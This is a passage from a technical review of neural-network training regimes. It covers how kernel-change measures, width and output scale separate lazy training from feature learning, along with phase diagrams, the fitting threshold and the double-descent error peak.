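Judged by relative change, the network on the left has learned features and the one on the right is fairly lazy, since the 2020 diagrams put the boundary between the two regimes at a relative change of one. But the left network's final kernel makes exactly the same predictions as its initial one, because the factor of ten in k(x) cancels with the factor in K⁻¹. The right network's kernel has become ten times more sensitive to the one direction that matters, but the other 999 directions keep the CKA at 0.96. Only alignment with the target classifies both networks correctly.

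Growth in size is common in practice. Deep in the feature-learning regime, the weights of a network with L weight matrices must grow by a factor λ of about (α√h)^(−1/L), as in the chain of equal weights described earlier. Geiger and colleagues argued that if this factor is the same in every layer, the NTK grows by λ^(2L−2). For four weight matrices and α√h = 10⁻⁴, the weights grow tenfold and the NTK a millionfold. In their measurements, the kernel change grew as a power of 1/α, with an exponent of 1.7 for six matrices and 1.25 for three, against predictions of 1.66 and 1.33. A huge relative change in the kernel at the bottom of a diagram therefore mostly reflects growth in size. The kernel can also change direction as it grows. In a residual network trained on photographs in two classes, the kernel grew in a pattern that depended on the classes.

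The activation function also affects the relative change. With max(0, z), which has a kink at zero, Geiger and colleagues found an intermediate range where the change falls as α^(−1/2), more slowly than the 1/α seen in lazy networks with smooth activations. They attributed this to neurons crossing the kink. The number of crossings is proportional to 1/α, and if each one shifts the kernel independently, the total shift grows as the square root of that number, as in a random walk. These shifts may be unrelated to the task.

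Values of the alignment with the target are comparable only between test sets of the same size, because the alignment of a kernel with no preferred direction is one divided by the number of test points. It can also be high before training if the initial kernel happens to suit the task, so it has to be compared with its starting value.

Theorists now have names for the two kinds of change. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls a change of size "kernel rescaling" and a change of direction "kernel adaptation". *Lecture notes* (2026) on the path from Gaussian processes to feature learning first derive a theory in which training multiplies the kernel by a constant, then one in which training corrects the kernel's individual entries.

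*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the two descriptions can be equivalent in a two-layer linear network trained with noise. The noise adds a constant to the diagonal of K in the regression formula, so the size of the kernel no longer cancels out. The network's training errors are proportional to the target, so only one direction of the kernel affects them. Stretching that direction therefore has the same effect as enlarging the whole kernel.

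### Regression with the final kernel

An experimenter can also put the NTK from the end of training into the regression formula. Geiger and colleagues did this for a residual network with 25 hidden layers and found that the frozen final kernel performed as well as the network. Atanasov and colleagues repeated the test on their polynomial networks. The errors of the final kernels matched the networks' learning curves at every α and at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000, and the kernels' predictions matched the networks' at individual test points.

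The match has since appeared in materials science. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports predictions of a critical temperature for materials. In one comparison, the error was 2.11 kelvin for the network, 2.24 for regression with the trained NTK, and 21.7 for regression with the untrained NTK.

Nothing guarantees such a match in advance. With squared error and a starting output of zero, the trained network is

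$$f(x)=\int_0^\infty k_t(x)^\top r(t)\,dt,$$

where k_t(x) holds the NTK similarities between x and the training inputs at time t, r(t) holds the training errors that remain, and the units of time absorb the learning rate. Every kernel along the way contributes, including those that training later discards. But if the kernel keeps a fixed direction while the errors shrink, and changes only in size, the integral reduces exactly to regression with the final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues describe how this can come about in networks with small initial weights. The kernel first turns towards the target while it is still too small to alter the output much, and afterwards it only grows.

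*Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) shows that the match can fail partway through training. A classifier built on the current kernel had a much lower test error than the network for quite a while, until the network caught up. The kernel evidently contained useful information that the network's output did not yet reflect.

The match between a trained network and kernel regression with its final kernel lets theorists analyse the error of a feature-learning network with the tools of kernel regression, provided they know that kernel. The match does not show whether a network has learned features, because it also holds for lazy networks, whose final kernel is nearly their initial one. A feature-learning network still differs from an ordinary kernel method because its final kernel depends on the training labels and so cannot be written down before training. *How does feature learning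 reshape the function space?* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for a two-layer network after one gradient step, which shifts each neuron's weights by a multiple of the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Regression with the resulting kernel then uses the same labels again, but the error on fresh test points is still a fair measure of performance.

Kernels can differ even when their predictions are close. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) compares the NTK of networks with many outputs to an approximation that takes less computation. The two kernels seemed to diverge in size and spectrum, but after 50 rounds of training their predictions were almost identical. The difference in error between regression with the initial kernel and regression with the final kernel is more informative than a close match in predictions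 alone. In the materials example, training reduced the kernel's error almost tenfold.

### Measures based on activations

The NTK is expensive to compute for large networks, so recent work looks at the activations of the last hidden layer instead. Nam and colleagues wanted a measure that uses neither accuracy nor labels nor the initial kernel, so that researchers could ask whether feature learning helps without assuming that it does. They relied on the tendency of strongly feature-learning networks to keep only as many features as their outputs need. A network with ten outputs may have hundreds of neurons in its last hidden layer, but the activations then vary along only about ten directions. Their measure is

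$$D_{LR}=1-\mathrm{CKA}(T,T_{MP}),$$

where T is the kernel formed from the last hidden layer's activations, and T_MP is the kernel that the layer would have if it contained only the directions its outputs use, all with equal strength. The richest possible value is zero.

To test it, they set the output scale by dividing the labels by α. All the networks fitted their training data.

| | α = 0.2 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
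|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 92.7% | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| D_LR (0 is richest) | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| CKA with the initial kernel | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Spread within classes relative to spread between them | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |

Only D_LR follows α in the expected order. The spread within classes, which should be small in rich networks, moves in the wrong direction. The CKA with the initial kernel shows no trend, much as in the polynomial experiments of 2022, although here the CKA compares activations, not NTKs. In another test, the experimenters combined strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, with almost no learning. Accuracy stayed at the 10% of random guessing, yet the CKA with the initial kernel fell from 1.0 to 0.20, as if the network had learned a great deal. D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0, the laziest possible value.

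Measurements of D_LR also confirm that a network can learn features without predicting accurately. When Nam and colleagues shuffled all the labels of a set of photographs, a residual network's test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 9.5%, but D_LR rose only from 0.031 to 0.034. The network had learned features about as strongly from meaningless labels as from real ones. However, D_LR is narrowly defined. It covers only the last hidden layer, assumes balanced classes, and equates richness with a small number of features, so it would not identify a network that learned many useful features as rich.

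*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* instead measures how well the network has separated the classes. The activations for all images of one class form a cloud. The experimenters project the clouds onto a few random directions, divide the classes at random into two groups, and ask whether a flat boundary can separate the groups. The capacity is the number of classes divided by the smallest number of directions in which this usually succeeds. Approximately,

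$$\text{capacity}\approx\frac{1+1/R^2}{D},$$

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to its distance from the origin, and D is its effective dimension. Clouds with R = 1 and D = 10 have a capacity of 0.2. Halving the radius raises this to 0.5, and so does reducing the dimension to 4, so two networks can reach the same capacity in different ways.

In two-layer networks trained on artificial clouds of points, capacity distinguished different output scales better than accuracy, weight changes or alignment with the labels did. But the same work proves that accuracy increases with capacity in a simplified two-layer model after one gradient step. If a researcher used capacity to decide which networks had learned features, finding that those networks were more accurate would therefore be little evidence that feature learning improves accuracy.

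### One scale or several

A single scale from lazy to rich suits the least demanding definition of feature learning, which requires only that the hidden activations for a given input change from their initial values. Simon and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the definition but agree that it must include at least this change. Networks can be ordered by the amount of change, and Geiger and colleagues found that curves of the relative NTK change for different widths coincide when plotted against α√h. The lazy end of the scale is also well defined, because when the kernel is frozen there is nothing else about the features to describe.

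The difficulties arise in the feature-learning regime. As the output scale fell in the artificial task, the clouds first shrank in both radius and dimension. At still smaller output scales, the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. A measure of only how much the network has changed would rank these networks in a single order and miss the reversal in radius.

The amount a network changes during training also doesn't show where it started. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* includes recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, trained on simulated laboratory tasks such as perceptual decisions. Networks whose initial connections had a simple, low-rank structure changed more during training than the others, so they count as richer. Yet all the networks ended with about the same capacity, because the lazier ones had started with more. The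 richer networks still ended with clouds of larger radius and lower dimension than the lazier ones.

More feature learning can make a network's features less useful for later tasks. The experimenters trained image networks on ten classes, then fitted a new last layer to recognise 100 different classes. Accuracy on the new classes rose as the networks left the lazy regime but fell drastically at the richest settings, even as accuracy on the original ten kept improving. Along with this fall, the clouds grew in radius in one architecture and in dimension in another.

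These results do not count against using α√h as an axis, because the experimenter controls it. However, a diagram needs a second measurement to show what the networks learned. Atanasov and colleagues, for example, printed a map of the kernel's alignment with the target beside their map of the error.

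## Width against output scale: where lazy training gives way to feature learning

On a map of width h against output scale α, the NTK starts to change substantially during training once α falls below about

$$\alpha^*\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt h}.$$

A network of width 100 leaves the lazy regime at an output scale of about 0.1, and one of width 10,000 at about 0.01. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues derived this boundary by comparing orders of magnitude in *Disentangling feature and lazy learning in deep neural networks* (2019), and tested it on networks that classified handwritten digits. Their 2020 revision used pictures of clothing for the main experiments and changed "learning" in the title to "training".

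### How far training moves a neuron's input

The derivation follows the weighted sum z that enters a hidden neuron. At initialisation z is of order one, and the neuron's response σ(z) changes noticeably only if z changes by order one. If training changes every z by much less than that, the neurons' responses barely change and the network stays lazy.

How much z moves depends on how strongly it influences the output. In the last hidden layer, neuron i enters the output through the term v σ(z)/√h, where v is a weight of order one, so

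$$\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial z_i}=\frac{v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)}{\sqrt h}\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt h}.$$

A neuron one layer further back affects the output through all h neurons of the last hidden layer. Each path contributes the connecting weight, 1/√h, times the sensitivity just calculated, also 1/√h, which gives 1/h. The h contributions have random signs, so their sum is about √h × 1/h = 1/√h. The same argument applies to every earlier layer, so the sensitivity is 1/√h at any depth.

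The loss contains the output α f̃ and a prefactor of 1/α². Its gradient with respect to z is therefore of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\times\alpha\times\frac{1}{\sqrt h}=\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt h}.$$

Each neuron has a bias, a trainable constant added to its weighted sum. The bias changes at this rate and shifts z by the same amount. The weights that feed the neuron change more slowly, at a rate of 1/(αh), because each is multiplied by 1/√h. But there are h of them, and each changes in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so their effects on z add up instead of cancelling. Together they contribute h × 1/√h × 1/(αh) = 1/(α√h), the same rate as the bias. The activations from earlier layers also change. Geiger and colleagues assumed that this effect is not much larger than the others, and checked the assumption by measuring how far z moved in a single training step at several widths and depths.

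A lazy network fits its data in a time that depends on neither α nor h, thanks to the prefactor of 1/α². Over the whole of training, then,

$$\Delta z\sim\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt h}.$$

When α√h is large, Δz is small and the output remains a linear function of the weights. When α√h is about one, Δz is of order one, which changes the slopes σ′(z) and therefore the gradients that make up the NTK.

This result agrees with the earlier estimate that the weight vector moves a distance of about 1/α. A layer has h biases, and if each moves by 1/(α√h), the vector of biases moves √h times as far, or 1/α. Widening the network leaves this distance unchanged but spreads it over more neurons, so each neuron's input changes less. The derivation doesn't determine the constants, so the boundary could just as well lie at α√h = 0.3 or at 5.

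Below the boundary, every z has changed by order one after a time of about α√h, long before the network fits its data. The output f̃ is a sum of h terms, divided by √h. At the start, the terms have random signs, so f̃ is of order one. By time α√h, training has pushed all the terms in a common direction, so their sum is of order h and f̃ is of order √h, a hundredfold increase at a width of 10,000. In networks with two hidden layers, Geiger and colleagues confirmed that the output grows linearly up to this time and that the growth is proportional to √h.

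The network's output is only α√h, which is far too small to match labels of size one, so the weights have to keep growing until the output matches the labels. This growth greatly increases the size of the NTK at the bottom of the diagrams.

### The evidence from trained networks

In the 2020 experiments on pictures of clothing, the networks had three hidden layers. Geiger and colleagues plotted test error against α and obtained a separate curve for each width. When they plotted it against α√h instead, the curves coincided, but only after an arbitrary affine rescaling of the error. For each width, they subtracted one number from the error and divided the result by another. In the first version of the paper, they chose these numbers so that every curve ran from zero to one.

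Two free numbers per width allow a lot of adjustment, but only in the vertical direction. If the transition always happened at the same α, the curves for widths of 100 and 10,000 would be a factor of ten apart on the α√h axis, and no vertical stretching could line them up. The match is therefore good evidence for where the transition lies. It gives no information about how much the error changes across the transition, because the rescaling removes that information.

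The rescaling was necessary because individual networks have extra, width-dependent error from their random initial weights. Geiger and colleagues found that the variance of the output between initialisations fell as 1/h in both regimes. When they averaged the outputs of about 20 networks, the ensemble error at a given α√h was nearly the same at every width. This is a stricter test than comparing the rescaled curves, because the errors themselves agree without rescaling.

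The relative change in the NTK provides another test without rescaling. Its curves for different widths coincide when plotted against α√h. The change reaches one near the boundary and falls as 1/(α√h) on the lazy side, as the derivation predicts.

The relative change in the weights is a less reliable sign of feature learning than the change in the kernel, because it can be small even in a network that is not lazy. Near the boundary, the weight vector of a deep network changes by only about 1/√h of its initial length, or 1% at a width of 10,000, even though the inputs to the neurons change by an amount of order one. Small coordinated changes in the weights are enough to do this because h² weights connect each pair of adjacent hidden layers.

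#### The exponent of the kernel change

On the feature-learning side, the relative change in the NTK grows as (α√h) to the power −a. If all weight matrices grow by the same factor, a network with n hidden layers has

$$a=\frac{2}{1+1/n}.$$

This is the growth law given earlier for the size of the NTK, written in terms of hidden layers instead of weight matrices. The exponent rises towards two as depth increases.

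| Hidden layers (n) | Weight matrices | Predicted a | Measured a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.50 | about 1.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.7 |

The revised paper compares the measured 1.3 with a prediction of 1.66, but the formula gives 1.5 for three hidden layers. The value 1.66 is the prediction for the networks with five hidden layers in the first version, and the paper's appendix lists it under that depth. It seems to have been left in by mistake when the experiment changed. With the correct value, the measurement is about 13% below the prediction instead of 22%.

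Even after this correction, the formula is only an approximation. Geiger and colleagues pointed out that the first and last layers may grow differently from the others. The same argument predicts that the relative change in the weights grows with exponent 1/(n + 1). The measured exponents were 0.35 for two hidden layers (predicted 0.33) and 0.23 for five (predicted 0.17).

In 2024, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues found support for the exponent on other data, using single-pass training. They measured the largest curvatures of the loss at the end of training as a function of the feature-learning strength γ = 1/(α√h). For squared error, the curvature is roughly the NTK divided by γ², apart from factors of width. In a network with L weight matrices, an NTK that grows as γ^(2 − 2/L) should therefore give a final curvature proportional to γ^(−2/L). They found this power in fully connected and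 convolutional networks with large γ, and γ^(−2) in lazy ones, whose NTK does not grow. This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because they had scaled the learning rate η as γ^(2/L). Gradient descent tends to hold the final curvature of rich networks near 2/η, which would produce the same power.

They also compared the predictions of pairs of networks on held-out images. Two lazy networks gave nearly identical outputs, and two rich networks agreed closely by the end of training, but a lazy network and a rich one did not agree. So the regimes differ in the function a network learns as well as in how much its kernel changes.

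### The line in the 2020 diagrams

Geiger, Petrini and Wyart turned these results into their two diagrams of width against α√h, using networks with two hidden layers. They first reduced each digit to 10 principal components and each photograph to 30, so that the fitting threshold would be visible at reasonable widths.

The line between the two regimes, where the relative change in the NTK equals one, should be horizontal because the vertical axis is α√h rather than α. The measured line is flat at large widths.

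At smaller widths the line bends upwards. Near the fitting threshold, a network has barely enough weights to fit its data, and it can do so only if its outputs and weights become very large. Such a network cannot be lazy at any output scale, so the line should keep rising as it approaches the threshold and never reach it. The experimenters saw the bend but could not measure it precisely close to the threshold. The α√h rule applies only to widths well above the fitting threshold, because its derivation assumed that lazy training finishes in a fixed time, and training becomes very slow close to the threshold.

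The measured power laws give an estimate of how far the line moves when the chosen ratio changes. On the lazy side, the relative change falls as 1/(α√h), so a threshold of 0.1 instead of 1 moves the line up by a factor of ten. On the feature-learning side of a network with two hidden layers, the predicted exponent is 1.33, so a threshold of 10 moves the line down by a factor of about six. A line originally at α√h = 1 would therefore move to about 10 or 0.2. With max(0, z) neurons, the kernel change can fall more slowly over an intermediate range, as (α√h)^(−1/2). If that range were wide enough, a threshold of 0.1 would move the line up by a factor of 100.

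A network with α√h = 3 is therefore neither clearly lazy nor clearly feature-learning, wherever the dividing line is drawn. Dividing the diagram in two can also hide its most useful part. On the digits, ensemble error was lowest in the crossover region, near α√h = 1.

### Widening a network at a fixed output scale

The boundary depends on α√h, so changing the width h can move a network across it at fixed α. The table shows the effect of increasing the width from 25 to 10,000 at α = 0.1.

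| Width h | α√h | Estimated movement of a neuron's input, 1/(α√h) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | order one |
| 100 | 1 | order one |
| 400 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

The narrowest network learns features, while the widest is close to lazy. The crossover is at a width of about 1/α², which is 100 for the α = 0.1 used here. It would be 10,000 at α = 0.01 and about one at α = 1, so every wide network with α = 1 is on the lazy side. To keep α√h at 0.5 as the width grows to 10,000, the experimenter would have to lower α from 0.1 to 0.005.

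This drift explains an odd result from the same research group, which had found that at fixed α the ensemble error was lowest at a finite width beyond the fitting threshold and rose again in wider networks. Geiger and colleagues attributed the rise to the ensemble's move from feature learning to lazy training as width grows, which increases the error if lazy training suits the task less well. Random initialisation could not be the cause, since its effect shrinks with width and averaging removes most of it.

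The measurements fit this account. For convolutional networks on digits, the ensemble error was about 1.7 times as high in the lazy regime as in the feature-learning regime, and it rose with width at fixed α. For fully connected networks on the reduced digits, the ratio was only 1.02, so the drift toward lazy training barely affected the error. When α√h was held fixed instead of α, the ensemble error stayed roughly constant as width grew. On a task where lazy training has the lower error, widening at fixed α should produce no such minimum.

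Widening a single network at fixed α both reduces the error due to random initialisation and makes the network lazier. If the error falls, a plot of error against width cannot show which effect was responsible.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* found the same confusion in studies of forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks when a network learns new ones. Some earlier studies had reported that wider networks forget less, and one had found that this advantage disappears with longer training. The 2025 experiments trained residual networks on a photograph collection, a few classes at a time. Wider networks forgot less when α was held fixed, but when α√h was held fixed, width brought no reduction and the forgetting curves of the wider networks almost coincided. The benefit that researchers had credited to width therefore came from lazier training. The paper explains that longer training removes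 the advantage because long runs at fairly large learning rates let the NTK change more and take the network out of the lazy regime.

The experimenters also found that the feature-learning strength with the best average accuracy over all the tasks was about 0.1 at every width they tried, on a scale where zero is the lazy limit and one is the rich setting. An experimenter could therefore find the best α√h on a small network and reuse it on a larger one, but reusing the best α would make the larger network too lazy.

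### A diagram at infinite width

A second well-known diagram has no width axis at all. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, studied networks with one hidden layer of max(0, z) neurons and asked how they behave as the width goes to infinity. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{h}v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where the output weights v start with standard deviation s_v and the input weights w with standard deviation s_w. All three of A, s_v and s_w may depend on the width. (The paper writes α for A, so its α divides the output, whereas the α of the other diagrams multiplies it.)

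Three settings are one too many for a flat map, but not all of them are independent. Luo and colleagues measured every weight in units of its initial size and adjusted the unit of time. The training equations then contain only two combinations, the overall size of a neuron's contribution and the ratio between the layers:

$$\kappa=\frac{s_v s_w}{A},\qquad \kappa'=\frac{s_v}{s_w}.$$

These two numbers still cannot serve as axes at infinite width. The kernel and mean-field limits would occupy the same point, because κ goes to zero and κ′ equals one in both. The limits differ in how fast κ shrinks, so Luo and colleagues used as their axes the exponents p and q in κ ∼ h^(−p) and κ′ ∼ h^(−q), which they write as γ and γ′.

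| Way of initialising | p | q | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel (NTK) scaling | 1/2 | 0 | Linear |
| LeCun and He initialisation | 1/2 | 1/2 | Linear |
| Xavier initialisation | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| Mean-field scaling | 1 | 0 | Critical |

Many programmers use the standard LeCun, He and Xavier initialisations without thinking about which regime they lead to. For a fixed number of inputs, LeCun and He initialisation lead to the linear regime as width grows, while Xavier initialisation leads to the critical one.

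#### The three regimes and their boundary

The regimes differ in how far the input weights move during training relative to their initial length. As width grows, this relative distance goes to zero in the linear regime, stays of order one in the critical regime and goes to infinity in the condensed regime.

The boundary depends on how large an output the network can produce while its input weights stay near their starting values. With h neurons that each contribute about κ = h^(−p), the output can reach about hκ = h^(1 − p). The network can fit labels of order one this way only if that maximum does not shrink as h grows, so p can be at most one.

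The network can avoid this limit if the output weights start much smaller than the input weights, which means q above zero. The output weights can then grow until they approach the size of the input weights, while the input weights hardly move. This raises the attainable output to hκ/κ′, or h^(1 − p + q), which is large enough if q is greater than p − 1. The linear regime therefore has p below one or q above p − 1. The condensed regime has p above one and q below p − 1, and the critical regime is the line between them.

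In the linear regime with p above one, the output weights may move very far from their initial values. The network is still linear in its trainable weights to a good approximation, because the output always depends linearly on the last layer and the hidden neurons keep their initial responses.

Luo and colleagues proved both halves of the diagram for general datasets, under some conditions. Their proof for the linear regime requires the kernel matrices of the training inputs to be strictly positive definite, which ensures that the lazy network can fit any labels. For the condensed regime, they assumed that training reaches a low loss.

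To estimate the behaviour at infinite width, they trained networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons on four data points and fitted a power law to the relative distance as a function of width. A negative exponent indicates the linear regime and a positive one the condensed regime. The exponent crossed zero close to the predicted boundary, and a similar experiment on handwritten digits gave similar results.

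The condensed regime is named for the way its neurons' input weights gather at a few directions during training. At a width of 1,000, the active neurons had done this at p = 1.75, whereas at p = 0.5 the directions were almost the same as before training. Two max(0, z) neurons with the same direction can be merged into one without changing the output, so a condensed network of 1,000 neurons computes a function that a much narrower network could also compute. The learned function also changed, from a jagged curve through the four points at p = 0.5 to a smooth one at p = 1 and straight segments at larger p. Condensation became stronger with width inside the condensed regime and stayed about the same on the critical line. Simon and colleagues list a related behaviour of rich networks, in which groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data.

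#### How the two diagrams fit together

A point in the 2020 diagrams of Geiger, Petrini and Wyart stands for networks of one particular width, but a point in the diagram of Luo and colleagues stands for a rule about how to initialise networks as they get wider. When both layers start at the same scale, so that q = 0, the two are related by

$$\alpha\sqrt h=h\kappa\sim h^{1-p}.$$

As width increases, a rule with p below 1 moves up the 2020 diagrams towards the lazy side. A rule with p = 1 follows a horizontal line, and one with p above 1 moves down, further into feature learning. At a width of 1,000, α√h is about 32 for p = 0.5 and about 0.006 for p = 1.75.

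The α = 0.1 example is a path with p = 1/2. It starts among the feature-learning networks at width 25 but belongs to the linear regime, because the regime depends only on the path's behaviour at large width. All paths with constant α√h have p = 1, whether the constant is 100 or 0.01. The whole vertical axis of the 2020 diagrams therefore maps to the single mean-field point in the diagram of Luo and colleagues, although the networks along that axis range from lazy to strongly feature-learning. The exponent q has no counterpart in the 2020 diagrams, where all layers start at the same scale.

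This difference affects the practical advice drawn from the infinite-width diagram. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, warn that widening a network at a fixed initial standard deviation can move it into another regime unnoticed. They recommend fixing the exponent instead, and would like software libraries to offer it as an explicit setting alongside the learning rate. Their warning agrees with the finite-width experiments, but fixing the exponent preserves the limit that the network approaches, not necessarily its behaviour at the widths people use. With p fixed at 1/2, a network still becomes lazier as it widens. A fixed exponent also keeps α√h fixed only on the critical line.

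Their exponent, g, also differs from p because it describes a single layer, whose weights start with standard deviation h^(−g). If both layers of a two-layer network follow this rule, the product of the two standard deviations gives p = 2g. The critical line then lies at g = 1/2, and g = 3/4 puts the network well inside the condensed regime.

Xu and colleagues report similar diagrams for the separate layers of three-layer networks, and condensation in larger architectures. In a residual network trained on a large photograph collection, the last convolutional layer had condensed much more than the first. They also trained transformers to apply pairs of simple arithmetic operations, using training data that covered 14 of the 16 possible pairs. As the initial weights became smaller, the networks went from memorising the training examples to solving new examples of the familiar pairs, and finally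 to solving the two missing pairs. Condensation also increased as the initial weights became smaller, but this correlation does not prove that condensation caused the improvement.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, also causes condensation, even when the initial weights have an ordinary size. The diagram of Luo and colleagues describes plain gradient descent with very small steps, so a network trained with dropout can condense at a point that the diagram assigns to the linear regime.

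In residual networks, depth partly takes over the role of width. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) derives a diagram for networks in which each layer adds a correction to a running list of D numbers. This diagram closely resembles that of a two-layer network whose width is the number of layers multiplied by the number of neurons in each. Training is lazy when the weights leading out of each layer start at a scale far above √D, and the features then change in proportion to √D divided by that scale. A diagram with only layer width on its horizontal axis therefore omits the contribution of depth.

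## Width against training set size: the fitting threshold and the error peak

The distinction between lazy training and feature learning applies only to networks large enough to fit their training data. On a map of width h against training set size P, a line separates networks whose training loss reaches zero from smaller ones whose loss gets stuck above zero. The theory describes this line in terms of the number of trainable parameters N, which grows as h² in a network with several hidden layers. The fitting threshold N* is the smallest N at which the training loss reaches zero for a given P.

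Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, located the threshold by starting with a network that could fit its data and narrowing it until training failed. They compared this failure to the jamming of loose grains. Each training example corresponds to a pair of grains that must not overlap, the weights to the grains' positions, and P/N to the density. At low density every pair can be separated, but above a critical density some overlaps always remain.

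### How many parameters are enough

An upper bound on N* follows from asking when gradient descent can get stuck. Let Δ = 1 − y f(x) be the amount by which an example misses its margin. With a squared hinge loss, only examples with positive Δ contribute:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{2P}\sum_{\Delta_\mu>0}\Delta_\mu^2 .$$

Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives the curvature of the loss as a sum of two matrices:

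$$H=\frac1P\sum_{\Delta_\mu>0}\nabla\Delta_\mu\nabla\Delta_\mu^{\top}+\frac1P\sum_{\Delta_\mu>0}\Delta_\mu\nabla^2\Delta_\mu .$$

The matrix on the left never curves downwards. Each example that misses its margin adds upward curvature along one direction, so M such examples make it curve upwards along at most M directions. The matrix on the right curves downwards along a fraction C₀ of the N directions and upwards along others.

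At a minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards anywhere, so the left matrix has to compensate for all C₀N of these directions. That requires C₀N ≤ M. Since M cannot exceed P, a network can get stuck only if C₀N ≤ P, and therefore

$$N^*\le\frac{P}{C_0}.$$

For tanh neurons, Geiger and colleagues measured C₀ at about 0.43, which puts the threshold at no more than 2.3P. For max(0, z) neurons and random labels, C₀ is 1/2. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) derives this value from the fact that reversing the signs of all the labels and of the last layer's weights leaves the loss unchanged. But the kink in max(0, z) creates creases in the loss, and training can stop in a crease even where the smooth part of the loss curves downwards. Creases affected 21% to 25% of directions at the threshold.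 Subtracting these from C₀ leaves at least a quarter of the directions to compensate for, so the bound loosens to 4P.

The argument assumes that every parameter affects the output. Spigler and colleagues checked this for well-initialised networks of constant width and found only one redundant parameter per hidden neuron. The assumption fails if a layer's biases are so negative that no signal gets through, or if the activation function is linear, because extra parameters then add nothing to what the network can compute. The bound also helps little in choosing a network's size in advance, since experimenters measure C₀ and the creases only after training.

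The actual threshold lies well below the bound. In networks of about 8,000 parameters with max(0, z) neurons and random data, Geiger and colleagues found the transition at P/N between 2.8 and 2.9, so N* is about 0.35P. At the transition, the number of examples that miss their margin jumps from zero to about 0.75N, or roughly a quarter of the training set. Most of these examples are still classified correctly, and the number of misclassified examples grows smoothly from zero, so a plot of training errors would not show how sharp the transition is.

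### Random labels, real images and training time

For random data, the threshold grows in proportion to P once training is long enough. Depth, input dimension and the choice between hinge loss and cross-entropy made little difference to the threshold, and the optimiser shifted it only mildly. Because N grows as h², doubling the width of a deep network lets it fit about four times as many random examples.

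A network needs far fewer parameters to fit handwritten digits than to fit random data, and the gap widens as P grows. The threshold for digits seems to grow more slowly than P and might level off, but the 2018 measurements are not enough to tell which. This is plausibly because a network has to store random labels one by one, but needs no extra parameters for a new digit that follows a rule it has already learned. The 2020 diagrams of Geiger and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, because the threshold lay at smaller widths for output scales where the ensemble error was low.

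The measured threshold also depends on how long training runs. Convergence becomes very slow near the threshold, as it does near phase transitions in physics. At P/N between 2.8 and 2.9, the networks had still not settled after 10 million steps. A network just above the true threshold therefore looks too small in a shorter run, and the 2020 diagrams show several edges for the black region, one for each time limit. In the 2018 experiments, some errors always remained in short runs on large random datasets, so those runs showed no threshold.

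### Why the test error peaks at the threshold

As a network grows at fixed training set size P, its test error falls, rises to a sharp peak at the fitting threshold N*(P), and then slowly falls again. Researchers call this double descent. Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on digits at three training set sizes, and the peaks lined up when they divided N by N*(P). Because the threshold rises with P, adding data at fixed width can also bring a network to the peak, so more training examples can temporarily increase its test error.

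Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, traced the peak to the size of the output. Suppose that the typical output had to stay at size one, and that training demanded a margin of ε instead of one. A larger margin is harder to satisfy and needs more parameters, so for small ε the threshold would be about N* + Bε, with some constant B. A network just above N* could then satisfy a margin of only ε = (N − N*)/B. Actual training demands a margin of one but lets the output grow, so the network satisfies it by enlarging its output by a factor of 1/ε:

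$$\|f\|\sim\frac{B}{N-N^*}.$$

Halving the distance to the threshold doubles the output. The measured outputs followed this law, although the experimenters had adjusted N* to get the best power-law fit, which makes the test less strict.

When the output is large, the network classifies its training examples correctly by a margin that is tiny compared with its typical output. The boundary between the classes therefore runs very close to those examples, and its position elsewhere depends heavily on the initial weights. The large output is harmless in itself, because multiplying an output by a constant doesn't change the predicted class. In the experiments, the test error and the variance of the output between initialisations both peaked at the threshold. This explanation is a scaling argument, not a proof. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists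 can calculate the peak rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but do not yet have a complete theory.

Anything that keeps the output from growing should remove the peak. Spigler and colleagues compared the test error at the end of training with the lowest value reached at any earlier step. The two differed greatly only near the threshold, and the curve of lowest values had no peak. Choosing the stopping point by test error introduces a small bias in favour of early stopping, but this is unlikely to hide a sharp peak. Geiger and colleagues expected weight decay and the noise of stochastic gradient descent to have the same effect as early stopping.

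The explanation does not depend on the output scale α. In the 2020 experiments, Geiger and colleagues found the peak at all three values of α√h they compared, in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks removed it in every case. This is expected if initialisation noise causes the peak, because averaging n networks divides the variance of the output by n. In a separate 2019 test, the excess error of an ensemble fell as 1/n. Very close to the threshold, however, the variance is so large that averaging a moderate number of networks helps little.

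### Why the error keeps falling with width

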